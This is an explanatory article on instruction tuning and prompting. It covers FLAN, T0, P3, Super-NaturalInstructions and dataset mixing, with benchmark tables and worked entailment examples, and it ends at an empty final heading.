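# Instruction tuning on collections of described tasks, and how it differs from prompting

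## Prompting, fine-tuning and instruction tuning: what each one changes

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out tasks described in words. Developers start with a model trained only to predict text. They write instructions for many tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions about a passage, and train the model further on the instructions and their correct answers. They hope that it will then follow instructions for tasks outside the collection. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, defined the method as finetuning on "a collection of datasets described via instructions". Prompting involves no training and leaves the model unchanged. The user changes only the input text, by wording the request well or adding a few solved examples.

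### What a base model does with a request

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The symbol θ stands for all of them together. Pretraining repeats one exercise across an enormous body of text: the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure nudges θ so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Written out for a text w₁, w₂, …, the procedure lowers the sum

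−Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the largest of its six open models this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) attributes most of the model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage.

Pretraining does not favour answers over other continuations. If a base model, which has had no later tuning, receives the line "Write me a 1000 word essay on glaciers", it may well continue with a due date or a second essay topic, as a page of homework assignments would. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to begin the wanted document with "This is a 1000 word essay on...". The model may have learned plenty about glaciers either way, but this opening is stronger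 evidence than the command that an essay comes next.

A small classification task shows the same thing more exactly. In natural language inference, also called entailment, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Take the premise "Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday" and the hypothesis "A neighbour bought a bicycle". The correct label is "true". A hypothesis that contradicts its premise has the label "false", and one that the premise leaves open has the label "neither". As a bare input, the item is just two sentences:

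```
Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday.
A neighbour bought a bicycle.
```

A base model will probably add a third sentence about Marta. A zero-shot prompt, meaning one without any solved examples, puts the task into words:

```
Decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.
Answer true, false or neither.

Premise: Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday.
Hypothesis: A neighbour bought a bicycle.
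Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, which are solved examples of the same task:

```
Decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.
Answer true, false or neither.

Premise: All the trains were late this morning.
Hypothesis: One train arrived on time this morning.
Answer: false

Premise: Two men are carrying a sofa.
Hypothesis: The men are brothers.
Answer: neither

Premise: Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday.
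Hypothesis: A neighbour bought a bicycle.
Answer:
```

The few-shot prompt contains two examples in which "Answer:" is followed by one of the three labels, so continuing the text is nearly the same as doing the task. The zero-shot prompt has only its final "Answer:" to produce that effect.

### GPT-3 and the cost of leaving out the demonstrations

OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, made prompting widely known. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights. In the few-shot condition, they filled the input with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The one-shot condition allowed one demonstration, and the zero-shot condition allowed only a description of the task in words. They used the term in-context learning for picking up a task from the input alone,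 and deliberately left open whether the model learns something new then or recognises a pattern from pretraining.

On several tests of reading comprehension and inference, GPT-3 did much worse without demonstrations. The table compares some of the scores Brown and colleagues reported with the best results they listed for models trained on each task.

| Dataset | Task | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
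|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | questions on a passage, some unanswerable | 59.5 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| DROP | questions that need counting or arithmetic | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on a passage | 60.5 | 77.5 | 91.0 |
| RTE | entailment, two labels | 63.5 | 72.9 | 92.5 |
| CB | entailment, three labels | 46.4 | 82.1 | 96.9 |
| RACE-h | high-school reading exams | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

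The SQuAD and DROP scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. GPT-3's figures for BoolQ, RTE and CB come from development sets. Its few-shot scores were a little lower on the hidden test sets, at 69.0 on RTE and 75.6 on CB.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples matters so much because a prompt without them looks too little like anything in the pretraining data. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fit that explanation. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a base model also gives probability to longer continuations that would be good English. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank and showed solved examples, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With a single example in the new format, accuracy was 72.5%,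 lower than with none, perhaps because one example is not enough to establish a pattern.

Demonstrations can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they do not reliably supply an ability it lacks. They hardly improved GPT-3's score on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance (49.4%) even with 32 demonstrations. The researchers tried several phrasings without success, and suspected that the model was generally weak at comparing two sentences, including on entailment tasks.

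### Three methods in one formula

All of these set-ups draw an answer y from the same distribution,

p_θ(y | I, D, x)

where I is the instruction, D the set of demonstrations and x the input to work on, here the premise and hypothesis about Marta's bicycle. In a zero-shot prompt D is empty. Prompting means searching for an I and a D that make the right y probable while θ stays fixed. Tuning means changing θ.

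Before GPT-3, the standard way to change θ was fine-tuning on one task. A team that wanted an entailment classifier would collect thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs and train a model until it gave the right label for each. After training, the input alone is enough, because the weights encode the task that a prompt would otherwise have to describe. This worked very well in 2020, as the last column of the table shows, but it produces a new set of weights for every task. Brown and colleagues also objected that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it and then fail on data from elsewhere.

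Instruction tuning also changes θ, but once, for many tasks together. For each training task k there are instructions Iₖ and labelled pairs (x, y), and training lowers the average of

−log p_θ(y | Iₖ, x)

over the whole mixture. This is the pretraining objective again, applied to the tokens of the answer. Only the data have changed, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* stresses: the model still completes text, but after enough of this training the likeliest completion of a question is an answer to it. Some versions of the method, such as MetaICL, put demonstrations into the training inputs as well.

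| | Fine-tuning on one task | Prompting a base model | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | θ, again for each task | I and D | θ once, then I and D |
| Labelled data for a new task | thousands of examples or more | none, or a few demonstrations | none, or a few demonstrations |
| Labelled data beforehand | none | none | a large collection covering many tasks |
| Sets of weights for ten tasks | ten | one | one |

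Fine-tuning on entailment only has to produce a good entailment classifier, whereas instruction tuning has to improve the model on instructions it wasn't trained on, and this transfer isn't guaranteed. Wei and colleagues tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets. The result, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on most of the datasets they tried.

### Two questions behind "tuning versus prompting"

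An instruct model (a base model that has had instruction tuning and perhaps further training) still needs a prompt. The prompt usually sits inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message starts and where the reply should begin. In the experiments in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), the instruct version of Meta's Llama 3.1 received a fixed line about being an expert at following instructions, then the request, all inside the template. The base version received only a start-of-text marker and the request, which often had to be worded to give more context than a direct command.

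"Tuning versus prompting" can therefore mean two different choices. A developer with a base model may be choosing between instruction-tuning it and prompting it carefully. Someone who already has an instruct model may be choosing between training it further on their own task, say on ten thousand labelled insurance claims, and writing a better prompt. If prompting works better for the insurer, that does not show that the base model could have been left untuned, because the prompted model had already been through instruction tuning. The developer also pays for tuning once on behalf of all later users, whereas the insurer pays for a single task.

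Much of the well-known evidence bears on the developer's choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT models to those of much larger prompted base models. But InstructGPT was also trained on human preferences, so the result cannot isolate what instruction tuning contributed. Such comparisons also don't always give both models the same prompt. In one of its tests, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the base model three demonstrations and the instruct model none, on the grounds that base models do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions. This is a sensible way to give each model a fair chance, but it changes D as well as θ.

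In the pipelines of 2025 and 2026, instruction tuning, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is one of several stages and rarely the last. Its data now extend well beyond classic language tasks. The mixture in *Motif 3* (2026), for example, covers instruction following, reasoning, coding, knowledge and tool use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning and distillation as "the standard paradigm". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well; in distillation, it learns to match the outputs of teacher models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) placed preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, between SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT can also come last. For its largest model, the K2 team ran reinforcement learning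 first, merged the resulting specialists into one model, and then used SFT to repair the remaining weaknesses. Both the Olmo and K2 teams also mixed instruction data into the late part of base training, still using the next-token objective. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on many instructions with their answers before instruction tuning, which makes it a less pure example than GPT-3 of a model prompted without being taught to follow instructions.

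### Scoring answers and holding tasks out

Suppose a base model receives the zero-shot prompt about Marta and gives "true" a probability of 0.06, "false" 0.03 and "neither" 0.01, with the other 0.90 spread over every other way the text might go on. (The figures are invented.) Anyone who samples a reply will get a usable label one time in ten. But researchers testing classification have often ignored everything outside the list of permitted answers C and taken the most probable item on it:

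ŷ = the c in C with the highest p_θ(c | I, D, x)

The model is right by this rule, which is known as rank classification. The rule tests whether a model rates the correct option above the others, which is easier for the model than generating that option itself. Rank classification can therefore hide the failure that instruction tuning is meant to fix.

When answers are ranked by probability, longer ones are at a disadvantage because they contain more tokens, so Brown and colleagues compared the probability per token on most tasks. On three datasets they instead divided each answer's probability by the probability it would have after a generic "Answer:", so that a phrase would not rank first just because it was common. Wei and colleagues noted that if a model splits probability among "true", "yes" and "it does", the listed answer may rank below another with fewer synonyms. They added the permitted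 answers to the input so that the model could use them.

The results of a transfer experiment also depend on what the researchers kept out of the tuning data. A held-out task is one they reserved for testing, but studies differ on how unlike the tuning tasks it must be. Under a loose rule, a model could train on several entailment datasets and then be tested on the Marta item as part of a "new" one, although it would have practised the same judgement thousands of times. Wei and colleagues set a stricter rule. They sorted their datasets into clusters by type of task and, before testing on entailment, removed every entailment dataset from the tuning mixture. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same is similar to deciding whether one follows from the other. They had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested.

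Even the strict rule covers only the tuning stage. Test items may also be in the web pages used for pretraining, where they are much harder to find. Brown and colleagues tried to filter them out of GPT-3's data but later found that a bug had let some through, and they could not afford to retrain the model. In their own analysis, the effect was close to zero on most datasets.

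## How labelled datasets are turned into instruction data

To build FLAN, Wei and colleagues needed instructions with correct answers for dozens of tasks. Writing them from scratch would have taken too much work, so they converted 62 labelled datasets that other researchers had published. Most early instruction collections began this way. People write the sentence patterns, and a program fills them in with examples from the datasets.

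### From a row to a training example

An entailment dataset stores each item as a record with named fields. The item about Marta's bicycle would look something like this:

```
premise:     Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday.
hypothesis:  A neighbour bought a bicycle.
label:       0
```

The label is a code: 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for the fields, and a program can fill it in for every row of the dataset. One of FLAN's entailment templates turns the Marta row into this input:

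```
Marta sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday.

Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that
"A neighbour bought a bicycle."?

OPTIONS:
- Yes
- It's impossible to say
- No
```

The target, which is the text the model should learn to produce, is "Yes". The template has replaced the code 0 with a word.

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, and each example used one of them, picked at random. They hoped varied wording would stop the model from tying a task to one phrasing. They wrote separate templates even for datasets of the same type, since a question about a film review doesn't quite fit a restaurant review.

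Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. In a sentiment dataset, where each review is labelled positive or negative, a reversed template supplies the label and asks for a review. For the Marta row, a reversed template could read "Write a sentence that follows from this one", followed by the premise, with "A neighbour bought a bicycle." as the target. The same row can then train the model both to judge an inference and to write one. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) later found in *The Flan Collection* that reversed tasks improved results on held-out benchmarks.

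The list under OPTIONS keeps synonyms from splitting the probability of an answer in rank classification. If a model without the list gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "true" 0.15, "it does" 0.15 and "no" 0.30 (invented figures), its answer counts as "no", although affirmative answers have half of the probability. In training, the target is always one of the listed wordings, so the model can learn to put that entire half on "yes". The order of the list varies between FLAN's published examples, so the model can't infer the correct answer from its position alone. Tasks with free-text answers, such as translation, have no list.

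### P3 and its templating language

A set of 620 templates written by a small team will reflect that team's habits of phrasing. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) instead collected prompts through an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. The resulting Public Pool of Prompts (P3) held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets at publication, an average of 11.7 per dataset. The researchers tuned a model called T0 on part of P3.

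The contributors worked in a tool called PromptSource, which showed them rows from a dataset and the text that their template produced. Its designers had to choose a format for the templates. Arbitrary Python code would have allowed anything, but other people would have found it hard to analyse or modify. A fixed menu of rules would have been easy to analyse but could not cover so many kinds of data. They settled on Jinja, a language made for generating web pages, in which an entailment template looks like this:

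```
If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}? ||| {{entailed}}
```

The double braces mark slots, and the three bars separate the input from the target. For a dataset with three labels, the writer can attach the list "yes, maybe, no" and have the target template pick the item at the label's position, so that Marta's 0 becomes "yes". Literal filling would leave the full stop after "Friday" in the middle of the question, but the writer can remove it with Jinja's text-editing functions. Templates can also contain conditions, so the writer can make a template produce nothing for rows where it makes no sense, and the program skips those rows.

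Webson and colleagues asked contributors for prompts that were grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task, and encouraged them to vary the style and the order of the parts. They removed prompts that required counting or numerical indexing. For example, some question-answering datasets store an answer as a position in the passage, but in the P3 versions the model has to copy out the words instead. P3 also includes reversed tasks, but the researchers used them only for training, because results on them would not be comparable with published scores on the original tasks.

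### Longer instructions with right and wrong examples

"Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" is enough for somebody who already knows the task. It does not explain whether a merely likely conclusion counts. The people who label such datasets normally receive much fuller guidance, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, encouraged their contributors to reuse it. Their collection has 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, each with one instruction in a fixed schema. It consists of a definition of the task, positive examples with correct outputs, and negative examples with wrong outputs. Each example also has a short explanation. An entailment task in this schema might look like this:

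```
Definition: You will receive a premise and a hypothesis. Answer "true" if
the hypothesis must hold whenever the premise does, "false" if it cannot
hold, and "neither" otherwise. A hypothesis that is only likely does not
count as "true".

Positive example
Premise: Two men are carrying a sofa.
Hypothesis: The men are brothers.
Output: neither
Explanation: Brothers might carry a sofa together, but so might strangers.

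Negative example
Premise: All the trains were late this morning.
Hypothesis: One train arrived on time this morning.
Output: neither
Explanation: The premise rules this out, so the output should be "false".
```

The item about Marta would follow. On average, a task has 2.8 positive and 2.4 negative examples. When training their model, Tk-Instruct, Wang and colleagues by default included only the definition and two positive examples before each item, the combination that worked best in their tests.

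The 88 contributors took some tasks from finished datasets and others from intermediate steps in making a dataset, such as paraphrasing a question. They also invented tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each contribution typically went through four to six rounds of revision with expert reviewers before they accepted it. Crowdworkers then checked the English instructions for typos and unclear wording.

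Wang and colleagues compared the size of their collection with that of earlier ones.

| Collection | Tasks or datasets | Instructions | Average length of an instruction, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 62 | 620 | 8.2 |
| PromptSource | 176 | 2,052 | 24.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 1,616 | 56.6 |

(Their count for PromptSource is slightly lower than Webson and colleagues' count.) FLAN has ten short wordings for each of a few dozen datasets, and Super-NaturalInstructions has one long wording for each of many tasks. Its predecessor, Natural Instructions, had even longer wordings, averaging 134.4 words, but only 61 tasks. The task counts are only roughly comparable, because one collection may treat a whole dataset as one task while another splits the same dataset into several.

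### The loss and packing

Whatever its template, each example ends up as an input and a target. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the target given the instruction I and the input x. Written out for the target's tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | I, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

The instruction and the premise affect each prediction but add no terms to the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict the question. In T0 this follows from the encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the network processes the input and another produces the answer. FLAN is a decoder-only model, which processes the input and answer as one sequence. Training code for such models commonly gets the same result by giving the input tokens zero weight in the loss.

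For the Marta item, the target "Yes" may be a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.06, the loss is −ln 0.06, or about 2.8. When training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. A target of 200 tokens contributes 200 such terms to the loss, so if the training code averages over all the target tokens in a batch, a long summary has far more influence on the weights than a one-word label.

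Templated examples vary greatly in length. The Marta input has roughly 50 tokens, while FLAN allowed up to 1,024 for an input and 256 for a target. Processors handle a batch most efficiently when all its sequences have the same length. Filling up the short ones with blank tokens achieves this, but most of the computation on the Marta item would be wasted. Packing instead puts several examples into one sequence, and about twenty items of Marta's size would fit into 1,024 tokens. In FLAN, a special token marks where an input ends and its target begins. Packed examples are unrelated, so implementations often block the model from using one example to predict the answer to the next.

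FLAN's training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total. The base model's pretraining data had about 10,000 times as many tokens, 2.49 trillion.

### How much of each dataset to use

Datasets differ widely in size. Among FLAN's entailment datasets, CommitmentBank supplied 200 training examples, while the third part of Adversarial NLI has 100,459. If a program pools all the examples and draws from them at random, nearly all the training data will come from the largest datasets.

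Wei and colleagues used two limits. They first kept at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset. They then set the mixture weights, meaning the share of training examples that comes from each dataset, in proportion to size, but with no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. If dataset i has nᵢ examples and K is the 3,000 limit, its weight is

wᵢ = min(nᵢ, K) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, K)

Under the second limit, training can still draw any row from a dataset of 30,000, but it draws from that dataset no more often than if it had 3,000 rows. Suppose training draws 70,000 examples from a mixture of three datasets with 1,000, 3,000 and 30,000 rows.

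| Rows in dataset | Share without the 3,000 limit | Share with it | Times each row appears without the limit | Times each row appears with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 14% | 2 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 9% | 43% | 2 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 88% | 43% | 2 | 1 |

The limit stops the largest dataset from dominating, but each row of the two smaller datasets now appears ten times on average, which makes those rows easier for the model to memorise. Giving all three datasets equal shares would repeat each row of the smallest one about 23 times.

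T0's limit is much looser. Webson and colleagues counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by the number of its templates. A dataset with 700,000 rows and ten templates would count as 50,000 examples. The division makes sense if each template's version of the dataset enters the pool separately, because ten versions of 50,000 add up to 500,000. This rule would not reduce any of the three datasets in the table, since all are far below the threshold. Wang and colleagues limited each task to 6,500 examples.

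Formulas that weight datasets by size ignore how useful each one is. For the Flan 2022 mixture, Longpre and colleagues started with equal weights for the main sources, then left out one source at a time and measured how much a benchmark score fell. They used the results to narrow the range of possible weights, and chose within it using their own judgement. In their tests, the balanced mixture beat the unbalanced one on every group of tasks.

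### From existing datasets to model-written instructions

Researchers trained models on many tasks at once well before FLAN. Google's T5 model, which T0 builds on, put a short tag in front of each input, so a CommitmentBank item began with "cb hypothesis:". The tag identifies a dataset the model was trained on, but it can't describe a new one. UnifiedQA, from 2020, gave its question-answering datasets a single layout of question, answer options and context. Researchers could then add new datasets of the same kind, but not tasks that didn't fit the layout. CrossFit, from 2021, was much broader, with 159 tasks by Longpre and colleagues' count. It was designed for learning from a few examples and had no written instructions.

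FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions added instructions to labelled datasets, and by late 2022 researchers were merging these collections. One merged collection, Flan 2022, has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. About 46% of its training examples come from the original FLAN data combined with some new dialogue and programming tasks, 28% from P3 and 25% from Super-NaturalInstructions. Longpre and colleagues, who built it, also added examples with demonstrations in the input and examples whose answers include written-out reasoning. Their templates vary in wording and layout, with the instruction before or after the demonstrations and the list of answer options sometimes missing.

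All of this data still reflected what researchers had chosen to label. Wang and colleagues noted that their own tasks leaned towards English and short answers, and few datasets of this kind resemble a request for a wedding speech or a packing list. At the end of 2022, two projects, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, showed a language model a few sample tasks and had it write new ones, including the instructions, inputs and answers. Longpre and colleagues reported that the resulting sets had about 82,000 and 64,000 examples, compared with 15 million in Flan 2022. They saw such data as a way to add variety, especially in creative writing and open-ended dialogue. But the model wrote the targets in these sets, whereas converted datasets take theirs from human labels, so training on them also teaches any errors the model made.

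### What the current open mixtures contain

Few developers publish their instruction data in enough detail to show how much of the older material survives, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does. Its 2024 recipe, Tulu 3, covered all of post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Ai2 used the next version, Tulu 3.1, for its OLMo 2 32B model, according to the March 2025 announcement that Willison (2025) quoted. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ettinger and colleagues built a new set of post-training data called Dolci. They started the instruct version from OLMo 2's mixture and replaced older answers with ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

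*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reused this data, reproduces the counts. The supervised stage has about 2.1 million examples, and the table lists some of its parts.

| Part of the Olmo 3 instruct mixture | Examples | Share of the supervised stage |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations between users and chatbots) | 302,406 | 14% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 11% |
| Python algorithms | 186,345 | 9% |
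| Following precise instructions | 136,833 | 7% |
| Science problems | 99,268 | 5% |
| FLAN | 89,981 | 4% |

FLAN's share has fallen from nearly half of the Flan 2022 mixture to about 4% of this one. Its share of the target tokens is probably smaller still if the answers are as short as in the original collection. In the next stage, preference tuning, FLAN accounts for a larger share, about 11% (16,120 of roughly 150,000 answer pairs).

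Two Ai2 releases from late 2026 have narrower aims than a general instruct model. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small base models. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a research agent with 4 billion weights, trained entirely in simulated search environments. A program generated both the environments and the search problems used as training tasks.

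## Zero-shot transfer: the FLAN and T0 experiments

FLAN and T0 date from 2021. Merged collections such as Flan 2022, from Longpre and colleagues, have since replaced their training data, and most current instruct models also go through preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The two experiments are still worth studying because instruction tuning was the only training either team added to its base model. Each team tuned its model on templated datasets and tested it on types of task that those datasets did not contain.

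### FLAN's design

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, pretrained on text from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% of it in English. They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. Seven datasets test entailment, for instance, and six test reading comprehension. Other clusters cover translation, summarisation, sentiment and general-knowledge questions.

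Tuning took 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number used in pretraining, and ran for about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. A model can't gain much new knowledge in so short a run.

The team removed whole clusters because holding out RTE alone would have left six other entailment datasets in the tuning data. They removed overlapping clusters too. Before testing on the cluster of reading-comprehension datasets that require common sense, they also removed the ordinary reading-comprehension datasets and the commonsense ones. Each test cluster had its own tuned model, so "FLAN" is a family of models, and no single one of them achieved all the scores below.

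### FLAN against its base model and GPT-3

Wei and colleagues scored FLAN on each dataset with up to ten templates and reported the average, which estimates how well a typical wording would do. They also reported the score for the template that did best on development data, which are labelled examples set aside for such choices. With the best template, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Picking a template this way isn't strictly zero-shot, since it uses labelled examples, but GPT-3's prompts probably had the same advantage. FLAN would still beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 datasets if judged by the average scores in the paper's appendix.

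The 25 datasets appear to leave out SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. Wei and colleagues learned by email that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for these two included other questions about the same passage and their answers, so GPT-3's scores aren't comparable with FLAN's.

| Dataset | Task | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot, average | FLAN zero-shot, best template | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
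|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | entailment, chosen to be hard for models | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| CB | entailment, three labels | 42.9 | 34.4 | 64.1 | 83.9 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| RTE | entailment, two labels | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on a passage | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 60.5 | 77.5 |
| OpenBookQA | school science, multiple choice | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
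| ARC (challenge) | harder school science, multiple choice | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions from memory | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 20.7 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| WMT'14 | French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 35.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

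Comparing FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, shows the effect of tuning better than comparing it with GPT-3, which had different pretraining data. On BoolQ, FLAN's average is 20 points above zero-shot GPT-3, but the entire lead comes from the base model, which scored 81.0 without any tuning. On RTE, the base model accounts for about ten of FLAN's 15 points over GPT-3. On OpenBookQA, the lead comes from tuning, which raised LaMDA-PT's score by 36 points from well below GPT-3's.

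On some tasks, demonstrations alone improved LaMDA-PT's scores about as much as instruction tuning did. With five demonstrations and no tuning, its French-to-English score rose from 7.2 to 34.7, almost the same as FLAN's score with no demonstrations. The model had evidently learned to translate French during pretraining but needed a clearer request. On Natural Questions, demonstrations helped slightly more than tuning did. On the three entailment datasets in the table, demonstrations didn't help at all, but tuning did.

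These comparisons change the prompt as well as the weights. LaMDA-PT received, unchanged, the prompts that GPT-3's developers had written for their own model. FLAN's instructions would have been a worse choice, because LaMDA-PT scored near zero with them on most tasks that require writing an answer. When Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". But prompts written specifically for LaMDA-PT might well have narrowed some of the gaps. Its few-shot prompts also held at most ten demonstrations, compared with up to 100 for GPT-3.

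FLAN's margin over GLaM, another Google base model, was smaller than its margin over GPT-3. With its best templates, FLAN beat zero-shot GLaM on 13 of 19 datasets and one-shot GLaM on 11.

### The same training without the instructions

Training on dozens of datasets might improve a model even if nobody described the tasks. To test this, Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning without the instructions. In one version, the model received only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." as the input and "Le chien court." as the target. In another, each input began with a tag naming the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

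At test time, the model tuned on bare inputs received FLAN's instructions, because the inputs alone would not have indicated what to do. The researchers tested the model tuned on tags twice, once with instructions and once with tags. The table gives average scores on four held-out clusters. Its last row is calculated from LaMDA-PT's scores on the same datasets when given GPT-3's prompts.

| Input during tuning | Input at test | Entailment | Reading comprehension | General-knowledge questions | Translation | Average |
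|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Dataset name | dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Dataset name | instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Bare input | instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| No tuning | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

The untuned base model scored 38.5, and multitask training on bare inputs left it about the same, at 37.3. Training with tags produced about half of FLAN's gain. The labelled examples came from the same datasets in every case, so multitask training alone can't account for FLAN's score of 55.2.

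The model tuned on bare inputs was first given instructions in the test, so the unfamiliar format alone could have lowered its score. The model that had tags in both tuning and testing did not face this change of format, but it still scored eight points below FLAN. Presumably its tags, like T5's, carried too little information about a new task.

The model tuned on tags beat the one tuned on instructions at entailment. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to CB, where the tag model scored 83.9. CB's validation set has only 56 items, so each item changes the score by almost two points. FLAN also scored 83.9 on CB with its best template, but averaged 64.1 across all templates.

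### T0: a smaller model with four task types held out

Webson and colleagues built T0 by tuning a much smaller model, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights. T5 is an encoder-decoder model that Google had pretrained to fill in stretches of text removed from web pages. Filling gaps is rather different from answering a question, so they used a version trained further on 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction.

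The T0 researchers held out four types of task at once, so one model could be used for all the tests. The four were entailment, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word-sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word is in use). They argued that entailment was a natural choice because most people can judge it without training. They also excluded from T0's tuning data every dataset that GPT-3's developers had used for evaluation.

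Webson and colleagues were stricter than Wei and colleagues about choosing prompts. They argued that picking a prompt by its score leaks information from the test task, so they ran all their prompts for each dataset and reported the median score. They also chose the model checkpoint using only results on the training tasks.

The table sets T0's medians beside FLAN's averages over templates and GPT-3's zero-shot scores.

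| Dataset | Task | Chance | T5 before tuning | T0 | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | entailment | 50.0 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| CB | entailment | 33.3 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 46.4 |
| ANLI R1 | entailment | 33.3 | 32.9 | 44.7 | 47.7 | 34.6 |
| COPA | picking a cause or effect | 50.0 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| StoryCloze | picking the end of a story | 50.0 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
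| Winogrande | coreference | 50.0 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| HellaSwag | picking the next sentence | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 56.4 | 78.9 |

Although GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights, T0 matched or beat it on nine of the 11 datasets, counting near-ties such as COPA as matches. T0 did worse on the other two, Winogrande and HellaSwag.

T5, T0's base model, scored at or near chance on almost every task, which makes T0's gains look very large. On StoryCloze, T5 did no better than chance, while T0 picked the right ending 19 times out of 20. T0 is unlikely to have learned how stories end from the film reviews and summaries in its tuning data. The pretrained model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed but could not apply it to a prompt. LaMDA-PT, which could make some use of prompts before tuning, scored 79.5 on StoryCloze and gained only 13 points from tuning.

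Webson and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of tests designed to be novel and difficult. T0 scored higher than T5 on all 14, though some gains were tiny. On logical deduction, where the model has to work out the order of several objects, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 55.4%. On syllogisms it rose from 50.0% to 51.8%, which is little evidence of improvement.

### How much the wording matters

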